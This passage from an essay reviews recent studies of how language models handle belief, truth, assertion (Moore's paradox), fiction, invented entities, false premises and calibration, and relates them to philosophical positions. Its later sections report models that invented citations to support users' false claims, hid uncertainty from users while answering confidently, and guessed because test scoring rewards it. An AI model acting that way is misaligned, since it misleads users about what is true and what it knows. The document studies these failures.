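The last two rows are hard to explain if the newer models don't understand that beliefs can be false, because such a model would deny that Mary believes a falsehood as readily as it denies that the user does. Unlike Mary, the user is present, and developers train chatbots to help users, partly by correcting them. Suzgun and his colleagues noted that the models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, calls this a "premature fact check". He thinks a chatbot should first register the user's belief and then, if appropriate, check it. The order matters in a clinic, for example, where a doctor may need a record of a patient's false belief to make a diagnosis.

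In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this explanation on ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They used 1,000 statements, half of them false, and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Undeterminable". With "I believe", they were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 49 points for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", the models were instead 14 points more accurate on false claims.

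Fact-checking would produce this reversal. A model that checks a true claim finds no reason to doubt it, and so denies that the user doubts it. The written reasoning also suggests this explanation. In a sample, about 43 per cent of the answers checked the claim. When the claim was false, 25.1 per cent of the answers that checked it were right, compared with 75.8 per cent of those that did not.

Nguyen and Salim tested whether checking caused the errors by adding an instruction that either required or forbade checking. The table gives the models' accuracy when the claim was false.

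| Expression | No instruction | Checking required | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

A single sentence of instruction could not have taught the models what a belief is, so they must already have been able to separate belief from truth. However, the right answer to every question is "Yes", so an instruction that merely made the models more agreeable would also have raised their scores. Nguyen and Salim addressed this in a further experiment by reducing the models' attention to the claim as they answered. In Llama 3.1 8B this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent. Its accuracy in rejecting false claims when asked whether they were true fell only from 83 to 80 per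 cent, and a mere habit of saying yes would have lowered it more. But the intervention clearly worked in only one of the ten models tested, and the study did not include the leading commercial ones.

Some of the "errors" may also be defensible. In ordinary English, "remember" applies only to what really happened, so a model that denies that the user remembers a falsehood could be following normal usage. This can't explain the equally large gap for "I am certain", since people are often certain of falsehoods.

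The mistakes are hard to reconcile with the thesis that chatbots are indifferent to truth, because in these cases the models' answers depend on whether the claim is true even though the question is about something else.

### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the English philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though the sentence can be true, since it may be raining without the speaker believing it. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts the first half represents herself as believing it, and the second half denies that she does. The absurdity comes from asserting the sentence rather than from its content, so the paradox can test whether a model takes the act of asserting into account.

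*Assertion and Belief* reports such a test on 12 models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, with 3.7 to 36 billion weights. The researchers tested each model with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. They made three sentences from each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed". The Moorean sentence ended "but I don't believe that", the coherent one "but that's okay" and the contradiction "but it isn't". They told the model that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether what she said made sense.

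Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them. The only model that departed from this order was Claude Haiku with reasoning. Moorean sentences belong in the middle because they are absurd to assert but don't contradict themselves. The models were not just rejecting a memorised string of words, because no family became more willing to accept the Moorean sentence when the researchers reworded its second half or inserted "the back gate is closed" in the middle.

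The researchers then kept the sentence the same but changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks her to read out the line on her worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This makes sense because she is not vouching for the worksheet. The table shows how much the classroom setting raised acceptance, in percentage points.

| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
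|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that." | −4 | +10 |

The third sentence is a control. Robin's worksheet doesn't contain the words "It's my turn", so she asserts them herself and the sentence remains absurd. With reasoning, the models excused almost nothing except the sentence that Robin read aloud. Without reasoning, a general tolerance of anything said in the classroom may explain some of the 40-point rise, but it doesn't explain most of it.

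### Speakers and listeners

A model could reach these verdicts by considering what Robin believes or by recalling what philosophers have written about such sentences. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers used the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener infers a speaker's situation by considering when she would choose the words she used. They illustrate the framework with four situations, which we can apply to the gate.

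| Situation | Does the Moorean sentence make sense? |
|---|---|
| 1. The gate is closed, and Robin has checked and believes it. | No |
| 2. The gate is closed, but Robin has no evidence and no opinion. | No |
| 3. The gate is closed and looked closed, but a feeling makes Robin believe it is open. | Yes |
| 4. The gate is open, and Robin knows this but is reading "The gate is closed" aloud. | Yes |

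Let *A*(*s*, *u*) be 1 if the norms of what Robin is doing allow her to say the sentence *u* in situation *s*, and 0 if they don't. Let *n*(*u*) be the number of situations in which *u* is literally true. A speaker prefers permitted sentences that are true in fewer situations, because they tell the listener more:

*S*(*u* | *s*) ∝ *A*(*s*, *u*) / *n*(*u*).

In situation 4, Robin may say "The gate is closed", which is true in three of the situations, or the Moorean sentence, which is true in two. The weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so she says the first with a probability of 0.4 and the second with a probability of 0.6. The listener then reasons backwards, starting from the probability *P*(*s*) that each situation had before Robin spoke:

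*L*(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*(*u* | *s*).

*S* is zero in any situation where Robin would never say the sentence, so a listener who hears it should rule that situation out.

The main experiment used 12 situations and 50 of the propositions. In the speaker prompts, each model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation. In the listener prompts, it rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. As speakers, most models followed a norm of belief. In situation 3, for instance, they expected Robin to say, against her own evidence, that the gate was not closed, and most ruled out the Moorean sentence. As listeners, they often accepted situation 3 as an explanation of why she had said that sentence. With reasoning, each family of models accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations that its own speaker answers had excluded. Without reasoning, the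 range was 2 to 34 per cent.

The models' written reasoning suggests how they reached their verdicts. When the Moorean sentence appeared without context, 70 per cent of the reasoning texts named Moore's paradox or noted that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. The researchers found no recurring pattern of reasoning from Robin's evidence and belief to what she might assert. They conclude that the models have learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes a similar habit, in which models sometimes identify the false belief test as a classic example in their reasoning before they solve it.

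The mismatch has other possible explanations. In most of the excluded situations that the listeners accepted, the proposition is true and Robin believes the opposite. People usually take "I don't believe that" to mean "I believe it isn't so", so Robin's words fit these situations best. A listener who has to explain an odd remark may reasonably choose the situation that fits the words, even if she would never have predicted the remark. Human listeners might do the same, but the study compares models with people only on whether the sentences make sense. The "speaker" in the experiment is also the model's prediction about Robin, so the ratings don't show whether a model vouches for its own statements. The researchers acknowledge, too, that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

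A model that recalls a rule may also understand it. A philosophy student who names Moore's paradox and then sees that it doesn't apply to reading aloud has understood something about assertion. Better evidence of rote learning comes from cases where the rule gives the wrong result. The researchers described a visitor who has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't shake the feeling that it will give way. So she says that it is safe but that she doesn't believe it is. In about half of its reasoning texts on such cases, Claude Haiku still applied the rule and rejected the sentence.

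### Stories, supposed facts and invented things

Someone who reports what happens in a story doesn't vouch for its truth, and a careful speaker marks this with a prefix such as "In the Holmes stories". Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that Qwen3-8B, an ordinary small model, does something similar. They put false statements in a slot labelled "facts" at the start of its input, and when the model went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as its source. The researchers counted this as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the statements as its own knowledge, but attributing them to the prompt does keep truth apart from supposition.

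The researchers also tested whether models can tell real things from fictional ones. They asked whether something was real or fictional, began the answer with "It is", and measured the probability that the next word was "real". A model's score was its average probability for 24 real things minus its average for 24 fictional ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and newly invented ones, such as the Ondari River. Models lost much of this ability after training on thousands of documents that presented a single false fact as true. Models kept most of it when they were trained on documents about many false facts and each document followed a label stating its false fact. The labels may have helped by marking the documents as supposition.

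An openly fictional setting seems to have a similar effect on a model's internal states. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model's internal signals of factuality hardly changed after a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, but changed much more after conversations in which the model played a role. However, the comparison used only two stories.

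Ideally, a test would require a model to use story facts and world facts together. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) does this with plot holes, which it defines using Lewis's account of truth in fiction. If a character dies alone and others later repeat his last words, a reader can spot the problem only by combining the story's events with the ordinary fact that nobody could have heard him.

Models do worse when a question assumes something false and nothing marks it as false. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only names that never appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. When they asked six widely used small models whether the things existed, the models neither denied it nor declined to answer 16.2 per cent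 of the time. When they asked what the names meant, the failure rate was 33.4 per cent. Overall failure rates ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B.

Jung and Gonen count any information about an invented thing as an error, which is sometimes harsh. A person asked what "entermolecule chemistry" means might sensibly guess from the parts of the term. But a guess should come with a warning, and a model that denies something exists when asked directly should not explain it when the question is reworded.

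Real questions contain false assumptions too. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rested on a false assumption. The five models tested answered these as fluently as the others. When asked outright whether a question's premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave sound premises an average score of 0.93 and unsound ones 0.84. Probes of the models' internal states detected false premises better than any measure based on their outputs, so the models had some information that they didn't use in their answers.

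### Pressing a false claim

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, varied how strongly the user committed to a claim. They wrote five versions of a query for each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. For the Sydney example, the versions would be, in order, a neutral question about whether Sydney is Australia's capital, a tentative statement of belief that it is, a request for the evidence, a request for an article supporting the claim, and a demand for such an article with citations.

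The researchers tested models available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With reasoning switched on, the models left 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims unchallenged across all five versions. In response to the strongest demands, they left 37 to 70 per cent unchallenged. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2 to 11 per cent but made the models less likely to give a neutral answer, including when the evidence was mixed.

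A user who demands an article in favour of a claim is partly asking for advocacy, so compliance with the fourth and fifth versions is weak evidence that the model accepts the claim, just as a debater's speech is weak evidence of what she believes. But a debater's audience knows she is arguing a side, whereas a user who asks for citations expects real ones. In a sample of 240 answers that supported false claims, about 12 per cent invented evidence outright, almost always in response to the two strongest versions.

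Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, would trace such results to the way models learn. He argues that a sentence can be likely or true without being both. He cites Léon Bottou and Bernhard Schölkopf's description of language models as "fiction machines", which write what the narrative in their training data and prompt requires. This fits a model that explains entermolecule chemistry because somebody has asked what it means, but not the models that interrupted users to correct their beliefs. Models tend to check a claim when the user states it openly, as in "I believe that Sydney is the capital". They are more likely to accept the same claim when a question assumes it, as in "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?" The studies used different models, so the contrast only suggests that models can check claims but don't do so consistently.

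### Confidence and guessing

Someone who distinguishes what is true from what sounds right should also notice when she doesn't know. A speaker is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the claims she makes with 80 per cent confidence are true. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that language models systematically overestimate their chances of being correct, and attributes this partly to human raters, who often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

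Sathyanathan and her colleagues found that in 57 per cent of the 240 answers that supported false claims, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but not to the user. In most of these cases it then made small mistakes as it gathered evidence, built on them and reached a confident conclusion.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make things up because training and testing reward it. They compare models to students in a hard examination. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a student who has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* points from guessing. She should therefore always guess, however small *p* is. If a wrong answer cost three points, the expected score would be

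*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

and guessing would pay only if *p* were above 0.75. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight well-known tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want the standard tests to change their scoring, because one more test of honesty would have little effect while the dominant ones still reward guessing.

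Training experiments support part of this argument. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This shows that scoring affects how often models guess, but it doesn't show that every false statement is a guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also repeat common misconceptions. A model may repeat a misconception consistently and with confidence, in which case a penalty for guessing would not make it abstain.

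A model can withhold more answers without getting better at selecting which ones to withhold. Jung and Gonen found that the models that most often declined to describe invented things also tended to decline more often when the things were real. A model that said "I don't know" to everything would never make a false statement, but it would be no better at telling truth from falsehood.

### What each position can accept

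Turing can treat all these tests as parts of a long oral examination and count both the successes and the failures as evidence. He can't give much weight to a correct answer on a famous puzzle, because a model may have learned the answer "parrot fashion" from its training text. The classroom variation is a better question because, like the sonnet examiner's follow-up questions, it is harder to answer from memory. Turing also can't set aside the mismatch between speaker and listener as a fact about the machine's insides, since the researchers found it entirely by asking questions.

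The models' failures on these tests don't support Searle's argument, because it never predicted that programs would fail. A perfect score wouldn't refute it either, since Searle already allows that a program could answer perfectly without understanding.

For functionalists, the pattern of results matters more than any single score. They can accept that a model has part of what it takes to understand belief, since a model that goes wrong when it checks facts but does much better when told not to check them has the capacity and misapplies it. But they can't credit a model with a full grasp of assertion just because it rejects Moorean sentences. On their account, the same understanding should guide both what the model expects a speaker to say and what it infers when she says it.

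Those who think words need a link to the world can point to the models' fluent accounts of things that don't exist. But they must also explain why the same models often deny that these things exist when asked directly, since the invented names lack a link to the world in both cases. Externalists can add that people's habits of marking fiction and hearsay are also part of the history of words, and that a model can pick them up from text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that a model's outputs mean nothing without intentions, have to redescribe every result. On their view, a model that appears to deny that a user believes something has only produced marks that an English reader would take as a denial.

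Philosophers who require a speaker to answer to error can most easily accept the results on guessing. If a change in scoring makes a model answer "I don't know", its earlier confidence reflected what the scoring rewarded, and Haugeland would say the same of its new caution. They have more trouble with models that correct a user who has only stated a belief, because a speaker wholly indifferent to error would not do that. They can reply that it is easier to correct others than oneself, and that a speaker who answers to error would also check the premises of her own answers.
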